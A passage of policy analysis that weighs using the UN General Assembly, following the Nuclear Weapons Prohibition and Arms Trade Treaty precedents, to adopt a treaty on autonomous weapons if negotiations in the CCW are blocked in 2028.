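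A General Assembly process would involve more states and give the treaty more authority. The Assembly can call a conference by majority vote, and the conference can adopt a treaty the same way. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons was negotiated at such a conference, where 122 states voted to adopt it in July 2017, less than four months after the talks began. No state with nuclear weapons has joined it. In the October vote on autonomous weapons, 163 states voted yes, which suggests that a majority for a conference is possible, but some of them may have done so only because the resolution kept the subject in the CCW.

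The Arms Trade Treaty shows how states could combine the two forums. States negotiated it under a consensus rule, and in March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked its adoption. Supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. China joined in 2020, but Russia stayed out and the United States never ratified it. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could also take a nearly finished text to the General Assembly if Russia or the United States blocks it in 2028.

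This looks like the most sensible plan, and it works better if supporters announce it early. The cluster munitions talks outside the CCW seem to have pushed CCW members into negotiating in 2007, and a credible alternative could put similar pressure on them now. The danger is that the text would still contain concessions made to win over states that then refused to join. Supporters would have to decide in 2028 whether to put that text to a vote unchanged or first restore the stronger rules they had given up.
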